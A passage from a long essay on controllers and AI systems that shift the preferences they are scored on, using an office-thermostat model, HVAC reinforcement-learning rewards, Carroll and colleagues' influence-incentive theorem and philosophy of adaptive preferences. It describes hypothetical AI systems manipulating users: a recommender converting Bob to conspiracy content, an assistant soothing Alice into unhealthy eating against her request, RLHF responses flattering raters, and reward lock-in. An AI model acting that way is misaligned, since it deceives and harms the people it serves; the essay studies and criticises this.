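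The rest of the loss doesn't reveal the drift either. Energy use falls every week while comfort holds steady, which is what the manager of an efficiency programme would hope for. To detect the drift, the manager needs information from outside the loop, such as a log of the settings, a similar office kept at 25 °C or the votes of newcomers. A new employee from an office at 25 °C would find this one about five degrees too warm, but in a large office one newcomer's vote would barely change the average.

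A fixed target has the opposite fault of overstating discomfort. The controller that aims at c₀ records a gap of half a degree indefinitely, even though its occupants have partly adapted and the real gap has shrunk to 0.25 or 0.05 degrees. It therefore uses more energy than they now need.

### Slow movement

Each week, the re-measuring controller's remaining distance to its resting point is multiplied by 1 − k(1 − s). With k = 0.1, this factor is 0.95 when s is 0.5 and 0.99 when s is 0.9. The distance halves in about 14 weeks in the first case and 69 in the second. More adaptable people's comfort temperatures therefore shift further but take longer to settle. In both cases, comfort temperature changes by less than a twentieth of a degree in the first week, far too little for anyone to notice.

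Commercial thermostats already adjust settings gradually enough that people may not notice. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes a Nest feature that shifts a household's schedule by a fraction of a degree a day, usually by about 1 °C in total. The biggest changes usually come while people are asleep or away, so "you may never even notice" them. SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A*, a Californian gas utility's filing, cites Nest's own figures for Massachusetts in the winter of 2015, when participants' set-points fell by an average of 1.3 °F (0.7 °C) over three weeks. These figures describe thermostat schedules and don't show whether anyone's comfort temperature moved. The feature also has safeguards that the model's controllers lack. According to Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features*, households opt in, each run lasts three weeks, and the program responds to changes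 people make themselves.

Slow movement makes short trials uninformative. A four-week trial of the re-measuring controller would cover about 19% of the total distance if s were 0.5 and about 4% if s were 0.9. Four weeks is long for this field, though. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports only 43 days of earlier home tests of learning controllers, across four studies.

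### When people adapt almost fully

As s approaches 1, the comfort term stops constraining the controller. At s = 0.99, the re-measuring controller settles 50 degrees above c₀, and the planning controller settles 5,000 degrees above it. The loss still penalises any gap between the setting and the comfort temperature, but people can come to find almost any temperature comfortable, so the energy term alone determines the office's final temperature.

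The field evidence is compatible with a wide range of s, since votes stay close to neutral in buildings at very different temperatures, while people in climate chambers tend to choose similar temperatures. s may also depend on how long people have to adapt. Before central heating, people relied more on heavy clothing, local heat sources and shared warm rooms. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* describes how the spread of central heating helped lead people to expect stable and uniform indoor temperatures. Such a change takes decades and involves whole societies, so a one-summer survey would miss most of it.

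### Limits on discomfort

An engineer might try to prevent the drift by treating comfort as a limit that the controller must respect. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with the usual weighted sum of energy and discomfort in a simulated house in Brussels. They centred the permitted band on 22.5 °C and varied its width. A strict limit generally behaved like a weighted sum with a very large weight on comfort. It used more energy than even the sum with the largest comfort weight they tested, and broke the comfort bounds less. In their simulation, the limit and the weight affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did.

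The weight on discomfort matters in the office model too. All three resting points are proportional to g, and doubling the weight has the same effect as halving g, so it halves every distance in the table. Engineers often pick such weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. Someone tuning a re-measuring controller this way would also be deciding how far its occupants will move, probably without knowing it.

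A strict limit stops the drift only if its centre is fixed. Suppose the controller may set any temperature within h degrees of comfort and saves as much energy as it can. If the band is centred on c₀, the controller stops at c₀ + h. If someone re-centres the band on the latest votes every week, the controller moves to the new upper edge each time and settles at c₀ + h/(1 − s). With h = 0.5, this is again 1 degree above c₀ for s = 0.5 and 5 degrees above it for s = 0.9. The occupants are still never more than half a degree from comfort. A planning controller under the same limit settles at the same temperature, because it can't cause extra discomfort now to shift comfort further later. To bound the total movement, the engineer would have to limit the setting u directly.

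### Targets that follow the weather

A target can also move without the controller being able to influence it, as when the score uses the ASHRAE adaptive rule. If the outdoor mean rises by ten degrees, the target rises by 3.1, and the controller follows it, staying g/2 above. Updating the target more often or planning further ahead adds no benefit from warming people up, so the controller has no incentive to shift their comfort temperatures.

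Building engineers already use such targets. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes two conventional sources of comfort targets: fixed seasonal values of 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, and the adaptive rule. *Estimating electricity saving-potential in small offices using adaptive thermal comfort* (2022) uses the rule's central line as the set-point, limited to between 20.9 and 28.2 °C, the values the rule gives at the ends of its permitted outdoor range. *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings* (Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) instead lets outdoor temperature change the weights in the controller's reward. In the office model, this would make g vary with the weather.

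An indexed target can be wrong for the people in a particular building. Suppose an office has run at 22 °C for a long time while the prevailing outdoor mean is 30 °C. The rule gives a target of 27.1 °C. If c₀ for the office is also 27.1 °C, the comfort temperature of staff used to 22 °C will be about 24.6 °C when s is 0.5 and 22.5 °C when s is 0.9. Switching to the indexed target would therefore make the office about 2.6 or 4.6 degrees too warm for them at first. With k = 0.1, half of this mismatch would disappear in about seven weeks, but none of it would affect the score of a controller judged only on the index.

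Collecting more votes doesn't necessarily fix this. Lamberti, Boghetti and colleagues (2023), in *Development and comparison of adaptive data-driven models for thermal comfort assessment*, used 61,710 votes to build a comfort model for real-time control. Its inputs are Fanger's six variables plus the monthly mean outdoor temperature, which stands in for people's ability to adapt. The model doesn't account for the indoor temperatures people are used to.

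The weather is also only roughly independent of how buildings are cooled. One office can't change it, but air conditioners release heat outdoors, and a whole city of them can warm the streets. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) uses a building model for training that makes the usual simplification that the controller's actions don't change the local air temperature.

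### Rewards in today's learning controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it widely to heating and cooling. A program rewarded by real people's votes could in principle learn to shift those votes, but most current controllers could not, because their rewards come from a formula or a simulated occupant. According to *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026), nearly all studies of this kind rely on comfort models for whole populations, simulated votes or data about the building.

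Many heating and cooling controllers have a fixed target, because their rewards use a fixed range of temperatures. The default reward in *SINERGYM* (2024), a software testbed for such controllers, combines energy use with a penalty for leaving a user-specified comfort range. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) penalises temperatures outside 20 to 26 °C in proportion to the deviation and calls this a standard choice. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) measures discomfort from the set-points and mentions live feedback from occupants as a possible extension, not included in the first version.

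Other rewards use PMV. *PIRS* (2026) puts the PMV formula from ISO 7730 directly into the reward. The office controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) acts every five minutes, and its reward combines predicted dissatisfaction, power use and changes in fan mode. Because PMV has no input for past exposure, a controller can't raise its reward by getting people used to warmth, though the reward also leaves out any adaptation that does happen.

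Thermostat overrides are the closest these systems come to a moving proxy. Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, trained a controller whose discomfort penalty rises when occupants override it, and rises more if they also did so in the past four hours. The controller receives a small reward when people are at home and do nothing. The occupants are simulated, with a comfort temperature fixed at 22 °C. When the controller does the opposite of what would bring the room closer to that temperature, the chance of an override grows with the square of the gap, from 25% at 1.5 degrees to 100% at 3 degrees. In the office model's terms, s is 0.

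Even without adaptation, this reward counts a lack of overrides as comfort. Liang and colleagues tested the trained controller on occupants who did not always respond to discomfort, capping the chance of an override at levels down to 50%. The total cost fell slightly as the cap was lowered, because fewer overrides meant a lower discomfort cost. The average difference between room temperature and 22 °C stayed fairly stable, so the controller scored better without making anyone more comfortable. In a real home, people might stop overriding because they are comfortable, have given up or have got used to the temperature, and the reward would be the same in each case.

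Simulated overrides can also be a rough guide to comfort. Korkusuz (2024), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, trained one controller on PMV and another on simulated thermostat overrides. The first kept PMV within 0.2 of neutral, and the second within 0.6. *CityLearn v2* (2024) makes its simulated overrides more realistic by fitting them to thermostat data, with separate models for different types of occupant and for summer, winter and the seasons between. The simulated occupants' behaviour can then change with the season, which the controller doesn't control.

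Some controllers learn from comparisons. In *Human-in-the-loop* (2025), the simulated occupant compares two temperatures using PMV for someone typing in sweatpants and a T-shirt. In *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Wang, Shi and Jones had a simulated occupant compare each day with the day before. Their controller improved the occupant's satisfaction by up to 23% over two simulated winter months. It is the only one of these controllers tested on an occupant model with an explicit term for adaptation. The term sets the preferred indoor temperature at 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, because people accept cooler rooms in cold weather, for example by dressing more warmly. The preferred temperature therefore changes with the outdoor temperature more than three times as steeply as in the ASHRAE rule. Wang and colleagues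 treat outdoor temperature as beyond the controller's influence, so the heating never changes which temperature their occupant prefers.

Comparing successive days would also be a poor way to detect drift in real people. In the office model, the re-measuring controller keeps the gap the same from week to week, so until the office reached 30 °C, someone asked to compare the comfort of two successive weeks would have no preference.

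Researchers who study change over time in buildings usually study change with outside causes. *Adapting to Change* (2025) examines how models of a building's thermal behaviour perform when insulation improves or occupancy changes. In *Rethinking Comfort Profiles in Adaptive Building Energy Management Systems*, Williams, Shafipour and colleagues recognised that occupants' behaviour changes over time in ways that differ from person to person. They wrote that reinforcement learning had no suitable method for handling this.

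If a learning controller received its reward from people who adapt, the resting point it approached would depend largely on its time horizon. In Liebeskind and colleagues, the learners with strict comfort limits discount future violations by 1% for every 15-minute step, so a violation a week away counts about a thousandth as much as one now. A controller with that discount would gain almost nothing by planning to change people over several months. It would behave much like the re-measuring controller, and could still shift their comfort temperature by five degrees if s were 0.9. Researchers could check this in simulation by giving the occupants a comfort temperature that follows the indoor setting and recording it separately from the reward.

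## The view that the target should follow the people

Some people would see nothing wrong with a controller that gradually gets an office used to 30 °C, since the occupants report as much comfort at the end as they did in the first week. On this view, people's present selves are the right judges of their present experience, because they are the ones who feel warm, bored or pleased. People don't usually plan an adult's dinner around what that adult refused to eat as a child. If the room or the music suits people now, a preference they no longer hold seems a poor reason to change it.

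### Letting offices drift

The most practical version of this view comes from adaptive comfort researchers, who argue that if a building's temperature drifts slowly enough, its occupants will adapt, and the building will use less energy with no lasting loss of comfort. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that each degree a manager adds to the gap between the heating and cooling set-points, in either direction, saves roughly 7% to 15% of annual heating, ventilation and cooling energy. The figure comes from simulations by Hoyt and colleagues of a standard office building in three American cities, starting from a gap of about two degrees.

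*The potential of the adaptive thermal comfort concept* (Hellwig, Teli and Boerstra, 2020) collects similar estimates. In an early case study of an air-conditioned building in Britain, replacing a constant 22 °C set-point with an adaptive one gave an estimated saving of 30%. Another estimate, based on 13,523 votes from air-conditioned buildings, was an average saving of 22% in cooling energy compared with a constant 23 °C.

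Employers have worried that warmer offices would slow people down. They spend far more on wages than on energy, so even a small loss of output could cancel the energy saving, and one influential meta-analysis found that office workers perform best at 22 °C. Parkinson and colleagues reject that finding, citing a larger body of experiments in which mental performance does not decline across a range of temperatures close to the adaptive comfort zone.

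Constant temperatures may also have drawbacks that comfort votes don't measure. According to Hellwig and colleagues, people in air-conditioned offices are more sensitive to changes in temperature than people in naturally ventilated ones. They also cite research linking constant mild temperatures to obesity and diabetes, and studies in which patients with type 2 diabetes benefited from time outside the neutral range.

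The weakest part of the case is the claim about comfort. Parkinson and colleagues proposed the slow drift but did not test it. Hellwig and colleagues report a German survey that followed residents of passive houses, which are so well insulated that they need very little heating. Soon after moving in, between 50% and 68% of residents found their bedrooms too warm. The share fell to 45% after six months and 35% after three years. Many residents did get used to the warmth, but slowly, and some still had not after three years.

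Comfort can also drift towards temperatures that use more energy. In 1935 the German health authority recommended winter room temperatures of 17.5 to 18.5 °C and regarded anything above 21 °C as overheated. A more recent study of 50 German passive-house flats found an average of 22.4 °C. A target that simply followed people's comfort would have risen with it. The researchers who want office temperatures to drift therefore want building managers to do more than follow people's comfort. They want managers to lead people towards temperatures that save energy, and they expect people's votes to catch up.

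### Preferences that fit the options

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms it by adjusting to what is available. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Critics consider such preferences irrational or a poor guide to what is good for a person. In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing.

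Bruckner assumes that an ordinary preference gives a person some reason to act on it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. People's preferences constantly adapt to their past choices and circumstances. A runner with a ruined knee may come to love swimming, and it would be odd to tell her that this love doesn't count because she would have kept running if she could. Adaptation alone therefore does not discredit a preference. Bruckner also distinguishes a change of taste from a false belief. A fox who stops liking a kind of grape has made no mistake, unlike one who wrongly thinks the grapes are sour.

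Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal to tell good adaptive preferences from bad ones. If the swimmer reflects on how she came to love swimming and still endorses that preference, it is worth pursuing. Bruckner accepts that this test needs more work. Some people would endorse muddled preferences on reflection, but requiring them to know everything relevant first would be too strict. One objection is that someone who aims very low to avoid frustration wastes her life, however content she is. Bruckner resists this objection because it depends on a standard other than her own.

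This defence only partly supports the view. A score based on current judgements counts every preference a person has, including those they would disown after thinking about them. Bruckner also addresses only whether the swimmer has reason to act on the taste she now has. Her later love of swimming doesn't settle whether a swimming-pool company may injure runners' knees to gain customers.

### Real-time reward

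In the dynamic-reward model, the view becomes an objective that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here θₜ is the person's evaluative state at step t, and the system maximises the expected total. This running total favoured converting Bob to conspiracy theories. The planning controller in the office model maximises the same total with energy savings added.

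Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement already pursue this objective, although their designers never write θ into a formula. Designers train the system to maximise the sum of rewards over time, where the reward at each step is a click or some other sign of engagement. Each click comes from the user in their state at that moment, so the sum of clicks is a sum of real-time judgements. During training, the system learns which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks later. Those later clicks depend partly on how users' tastes change, so the system can learn to exploit the changes without representing taste separately.

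The match is exact only if a user's history reveals enough about their current state, different users change in similar ways, and the training data covers the range of users and states that the system will meet. Otherwise the system learns from a blend of many people's judgements in many states. The description of industry practice rests on a 2021 survey, and companies may have changed their methods since.

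Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objective with a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person earns points for finished dishes and also gets enjoyment from each delivery, equal to θ for an onion and 1 − θ for a plate. Doing a task makes the person like it more, because each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves onions can get up to three points of enjoyment per soup, while someone who loves plates can get only one.

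Suppose the person starts out caring only about plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward then has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions instead, which they will soon come to enjoy doing. Their new preference is what philosophers call an adaptive preference, but the robot chose the options that the person adapted to.

### Judging the whole course from the end

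A variant of the view lets the person at the end judge everything that happened. People often understand an experience better afterwards, as when a student resents a demanding teacher and is later grateful. The objective, called final reward, replaces θₜ with the person's last evaluative state:

U_final = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the same steps

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare complete responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the model scores highly. If each word counts as a step, the rater judges the earlier words after being influenced by the whole response. A response that flatters raters, sounds authoritative or hides a weakness can get a higher rating by changing how the rater judges it.

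The comparison is somewhat strained, as Carroll and colleagues concede, because it assumes that raters start each response in the same frame of mind and that a few paragraphs can change how they evaluate what they read. If a whole response counts as a single step, the same training looks more like optimising only the immediate reward.

Final reward gives a system more freedom to change people because it excludes the judgements of their earlier selves. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy content, real-time reward favours converting him only over horizons longer than two steps, but final reward favours it even over one. The office is a milder example. Under real-time reward, a sudden jump from 22 to 27 °C counts against the controller because people are uncomfortable until they adapt. Under final reward, people who have since adapted to 27 °C would judge those first weeks too and find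 nothing wrong with them, so the advice to move in small steps would lose its justification.

### When changing people pays

The robot's incentive to block the plates is an example of what Carroll and colleagues call an influence incentive. An objective creates one when every policy that is optimal for it makes people's reward functions depart from the inaction baseline. Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward must create an influence incentive.

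The theorem covers a simplified case. The world has finitely many states and nothing in it happens by chance. The person starts in evaluative state θ₀ and can move to only one other, θ₁. The move requires a particular influencing action, which the system can reach an opportunity to take, and it is permanent. For a policy π that starts with the world in state s and the person in state θ, the long-run average reward is

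r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit of U_RT / h as the number of steps, h, grows without bound

Write s₀ for the starting state of the world and s* for its state just after the influencing action. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive number ε, where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person. In words, the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than it could ever get from the person left unchanged. If so, then for every long enough horizon H, all the policies that maximise real-time reward change the person.

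To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a plan that beats every policy that leaves the person alone. The system goes to the state where it can take the influencing action, takes that action, and then follows π. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps and may lose a lot of reward, but the loss is also fixed, so its effect on the average reward per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The plan's long-run average therefore equals that of π after the change, which is more than ε above the average of any policy that leaves the person alone. Over a long enough horizon of h steps, the plan's total lead is more than εh. Because the model is finite, a single horizon is long enough for the plan to beat all those policies.

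Even a small gain in satisfaction can give a system reason to change a user's tastes. Suppose a user's satisfaction averages 5 points a day and would average 5.1 after the change, but the user loses 30 points of satisfaction during the transition. The gain would make up the loss in 300 days, so a system maximising total satisfaction should make the change if it plans a year ahead but not if it plans six months ahead. A smaller gain would take longer to make up the loss but would still do so eventually, which is why some researchers would shorten the planning horizon.

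The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and in some cases it could be longer than any real system plans for. The theorem also requires the change to be permanent, so it doesn't cover Bob, who reverts when the system does nothing, or the office, where comfort temperatures can drift back. But direct calculation shows the same incentive in both cases.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) restates the worry for AI assistants that try to improve a user's well-being over time. It argues that unconstrained optimisation ignores how the system's actions shape the user's future preferences and beliefs, including through manipulation. The theorem suggests a further danger, that a system with a long horizon may take these effects into account and exploit them.

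### Adding up one person's scores

A defender of this view could accept the theorem but deny that it counts against the view. If the changed person really is more satisfied for years, perhaps the system should make the change.

An example from Carroll and colleagues makes this view hard to accept. A person in their original state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts them in a changed state, in which they score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Leaving them alone returns them to the original state. In both states they prefer being left alone, by 5 points. Leaving them alone for ten steps gives a total reward of 50. Influencing them for nine steps and stopping at the tenth gives 0, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of 185. A system that maximises real-time reward would therefore override a preference that the person holds both before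 and after the change.

The defender still has a case if the influence has made the person happier, but if it has only made them a more generous rater, the extra 135 points represent no gain in happiness. Adding the scores also assumes that they share a common scale, which was in doubt for Bob, and that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

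The original person cannot reliably prevent an unwanted change by scoring it low enough to outweigh all the later gains, because the changed person could raise their own scores in response. The original person would then have to go lower still. This process has no natural end, and the resulting scores would not measure either person's satisfaction.

### Changes that people ask for

Defenders can also point out that people often want to be influenced. A student hires a tutor partly to dislike algebra less, and a patient may go to therapy to care less about other people's approval. Carroll and colleagues agree that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Their definition of an influence incentive covers both good and bad changes, so the theorem doesn't show that the changes it predicts are harmful.

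This is a good reply when people ask for a change beforehand and are still glad of it afterwards. But in those cases the request and the later approval justify the change, and real-time reward includes no term for the request. A tutoring program scored on a student's enjoyment of each lesson could teach the student to enjoy algebra, but it could also get the student to enjoy easy exercises, which might be quicker.

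Carroll and colleagues describe a case that the reply doesn't cover. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging good habits. It therefore soothes Alice's worries and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Alice asked for help changing how she ate, but the assistant changed how she felt about her health instead. Her satisfaction doesn't improve the health problems that led her to ask.

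### Changes that seem to harm nobody

The warmer office looks like the best case for the view. The recommended summer set-points stay within PMV's comfort zone, people can dress more lightly, the manager can reverse the change within weeks, and everyone benefits from lower emissions. If most of the staff soon find the new temperature comfortable, their old preference for 22 °C is a weak reason to keep cooling the building. Letting the target follow them also stops it from overstating their discomfort.

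The reply doesn't cover people who fail to adapt, like the third of passive-house residents who still found their bedrooms too warm after three years. Real-time reward adds up everyone's scores, so a large enough gain for other people can outweigh the discomfort of those who don't adapt indefinitely. Fans, windows and relaxed dress codes would help, and Parkinson and colleagues expect people to adapt more when they have more such options. The reply also doesn't cover a group that adapts almost fully, for whom someone would have to set a maximum temperature on other grounds.

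An office manager can check staff health, output and energy bills, none of which depends on whether the staff have come to like the warmth. A music service has far fewer independent measures for judging a change in listeners' taste. With conspiracy content, the change is even harder to judge, because people would disagree with their earlier selves about whether it did any harm.

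## The view that the target should be held fixed

People who want to hold the target fixed don't think reports of satisfaction should set the standard, because people can get used to bad conditions. An office worker used to 30 °C and a villager used to dirty water may both honestly say they are content. If satisfaction is the measure, someone can improve the score by getting people used to less. A standard that ignores what people have got used to would prevent this.

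### Contentment with too little

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster put the argument compactly in 1983, using the fable of the fox and the grapes. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter of the reissued book, asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify excluding him. The reasoning is circular in the same way when a country cools its offices to 22 °C and then cites the votes of the staff as a reason to keep them there. Elster's argument removes a bad reason for excluding the fox, but it doesn't show that he ought to have the grapes.

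The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum notes in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that Elster's definition of an adaptive preference leaves out desires that someone else produced by deliberate manipulation. Bob's taste for conspiracy content is therefore closer to a manipulated desire than to sour grapes. The objection still applies, because a company that has created a taste can't defend doing so merely by pointing out that it now satisfies that taste.

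The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar argument to living standards. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen denies that this man is doing well just because he is happy. He thinks happiness is valuable but can't stand in for the other things that are valuable too.

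Measuring how strongly people desire things doesn't solve the problem. People with little hope learn not to want what they can't have, bringing their "desires in line with feasibilities". If a government judged need by the strength of people's desires, those who had given up would appear to need the least. Sen still allows that a desire can be evidence of what a person values.

Nussbaum describes a survey, cited by Sen, in which researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Among the widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. Nussbaum and Sen find this striking because Indian widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. A clinic that allocated treatment by complaints would have given most of it to the men. The percentages alone can't show whether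 the widows felt well or had learned not to complain.

### Nussbaum's list

Sen doesn't give a full list of what matters, and Nussbaum thinks the argument needs one because adjusting to reality is often sensible. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum gave up hoping to be the best opera singer in the world. A woman who has come to accept beatings as part of marriage has also adjusted to her circumstances. We need to know what people are entitled to in order to explain why only her case calls for a remedy.

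Nussbaum (2011), in *The Central Capabilities*, proposes ten such entitlements. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, which requires both personal ability and suitable circumstances. The list covers:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health, including food and shelter
- bodily integrity, including safety from violence
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
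- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and question one's own plan of life
- affiliation with others, on terms of respect
- a relationship with animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

A just society must bring every citizen above a threshold in all ten capabilities. Neither money nor a surplus of one capability can make up for a lack of another. In an optimiser, the list would work as ten separate minimums, and no gain in satisfaction could compensate for falling below one of them, as it could in a weighted sum.

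Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they hadn't considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A system that scored the programme by counting complaints would have rated it a failure.

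Nussbaum also gives people's desires a supporting role. Women who have learned to read don't want to lose the ability, and she counts this in favour of the list. This is weak evidence on its own, since influenced Bob wouldn't want to go back either. Nussbaum therefore trusts people more when they are informed, free from intimidation and secure against desperate want. As she acknowledges, these conditions overlap heavily with the list, so agreement reached under them isn't fully independent support for it.

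### Limits on temperature

Sen quotes the British economist Arthur Pigou, who wanted a national minimum to be "an objective minimum of conditions" rather than a minimum of satisfaction. Pigou's minimum included housing, medical care, food and safety at work. A minimum permitted indoor temperature would be the same kind of standard.

Most of the lifelong southerners in the Chinese survey by Luo and colleagues were comfortable in winter without district heating. A controller that followed comfort votes might therefore heat their homes very little. A health limit would depend on how cold affects the body, since people can be at risk without feeling uncomfortable. Predicted mean vote (PMV) is also a fixed standard, but it predicts how warm people will feel, so a room that fails it may still be safe.

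Even when the standard is fixed as good health, the temperature that protects it can vary from person to person. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom eats more but is worse nourished because of a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease. Their nourishment is what matters, and people need different amounts of food to be equally well nourished. In the same way, a frail person may need a warmer room than a healthy person to stay equally well. People who have worked in the heat for weeks also sweat more, so their safe maximum may be higher than a newcomer's.

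Suppose the office model has a ceiling of 28 °C. If people adapt almost fully (s = 0.9), both controllers stop at 28 °C, with a comfort temperature of 27.7 °C. Without the ceiling, the controller that re-measures every week would settle at 30 °C and the planning controller at 75 °C. If people adapt halfway (s = 0.5), the two controllers settle at 26 and 27 °C as before, so the ceiling has no effect. The ceiling rules out dangerous temperatures but doesn't determine which safe temperature is best, and with very adaptable occupants the energy term pushes the office temperature up to the ceiling.

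### Learning what people want once

The machine-learning version of the view takes its fixed standard from the person. A designer learns the person's reward function at the start and the system then optimises it without updating it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here θ₀ is the person's initial evaluative state, which is used to score every later step. Carroll and colleagues see this as one way to interpret reward modelling, in which developers first train a model to predict people's judgements and then train a system to score well on that model.

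Defenders expect a fixed target to remove the incentive to change people. A system that maximises real-time reward can gain by making a harsh judge more generous. A system that maximises initial reward gains nothing by doing so, because later judgements don't count towards its total. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system will never show him conspiracy content, even if he would come to like it. Alice's assistant would gain nothing by soothing her worries about unhealthy food, because it would still be judged by the standards she had when she asked for help.

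Initial reward also gives a better answer for the person who prefers being left alone both before and after a change but scores everything higher afterwards. Under real-time reward, the best plan was to influence this person for nine of ten steps. By the person's original scores, that plan is worth 5 and leaving them alone is worth 50.

Sen uses an economist's example with a similar structure. Suppose a person always prefers basket B to basket A, but gets less satisfaction from everything as time passes. In the first year, A would give 3 units of satisfaction and B 4. In the second year, A would give 1 and B 2. If the person has A in the first year and B in the second, their satisfaction falls from 3 to 2 even though they now have the basket they prefer. A person's ranking can be a better guide than their level of satisfaction when the ranking stays the same, but cases in which the ranking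 also changes are harder.

### Lock-in

Optimising for Bob's initial reward function protects natural Bob because Bob starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his reward function, the system will show him conspiracy content at every step. If he then returns to his natural state by chance, he no longer wants the content, but the system still uses his old scores, so it shows him more and converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

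A therapy chatbot could do similar damage less noticeably. In another of their examples, developers learn a reward model from a user called Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. They then train the chatbot on simulated conversations to maximise long-term reward according to that model. The chatbot may learn to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them.

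Relearning the reward function from time to time can be a weak remedy, because the person may ask to stay as they are. Suppose Bob has a 1% chance at each step of slipping back to his natural state, and the system reconverts him at the next step. A survey at a random moment will find him influenced 99% of the time, and he will then ask for more of the same. If the designer surveys him once a year, it will take a hundred years on average to catch him in his natural state. More frequent surveys would free him sooner, but only because he sometimes changes his mind despite the system.

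Lock-in also affects buildings. Suppose an office has run at 22 °C for years and its staff have come to like that temperature. A controller that optimises only for comfort and measures their preferred temperature once will keep the office at 22 °C indefinitely. In the office model, the controller that re-measures every week does better, because it slowly returns the office to 25 °C.

The philosophical argument for a fixed standard does not support using a person's initial reward function as that standard. Elster, Sen and Nussbaum distrust wants formed under bad conditions, and a person's first recorded wants may be of that kind. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian worker at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma didn't complain, because she thought that was how things were and would be. A system that learned her reward function then would keep treating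 the unequal wage as acceptable, whereas a system that used Nussbaum's list of central capabilities would count it as a wrong from the start.

### Derek the poet

Lock-in keeps people as they were, but the initial reward can also give a system a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

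The assistant maximises reward as judged by Derek at the start, so it encourages him to become a poet. This changes his reward function, and he now scores each further step of the poet's life at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original reward function. Without its encouragement, he would never have changed in this way. The objective therefore creates an influence incentive, even though the assistant's reward comes from the poetry and the change in his judgement is only a side effect.

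Lowering the later score from −10 to −10,000 would not change the assistant's best policy, because the sum contains only the original Derek's scores. The assistant would therefore continue however miserable Derek later became.

One could reply that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. People knowingly take on hard careers, and a friend who gave up on Derek's ambition at the first sign of distress wouldn't be much help. But Derek no longer shares the goal he is suffering for, and Carroll and colleagues think it is wrong to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they have given up. A designer could learn in advance how much unhappiness Derek would accept, but Derek would be estimating this without ever having lived as a poet.

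The office model contains a mild version of this side effect. The controller with a fixed target settles slightly above it to save energy, which raises the occupants' comfort temperature a little. This change does not help the controller meet its target. The fixed target keeps the change small, whereas nothing limits how far Derek moves.

### The charge of paternalism

A list of goods that doesn't depend on people's preferences avoids locking in what they first wanted, but critics object that whoever writes it is telling other people what is good for them. Nussbaum recognises that her list conflicts with some preferences women have about their own lives.

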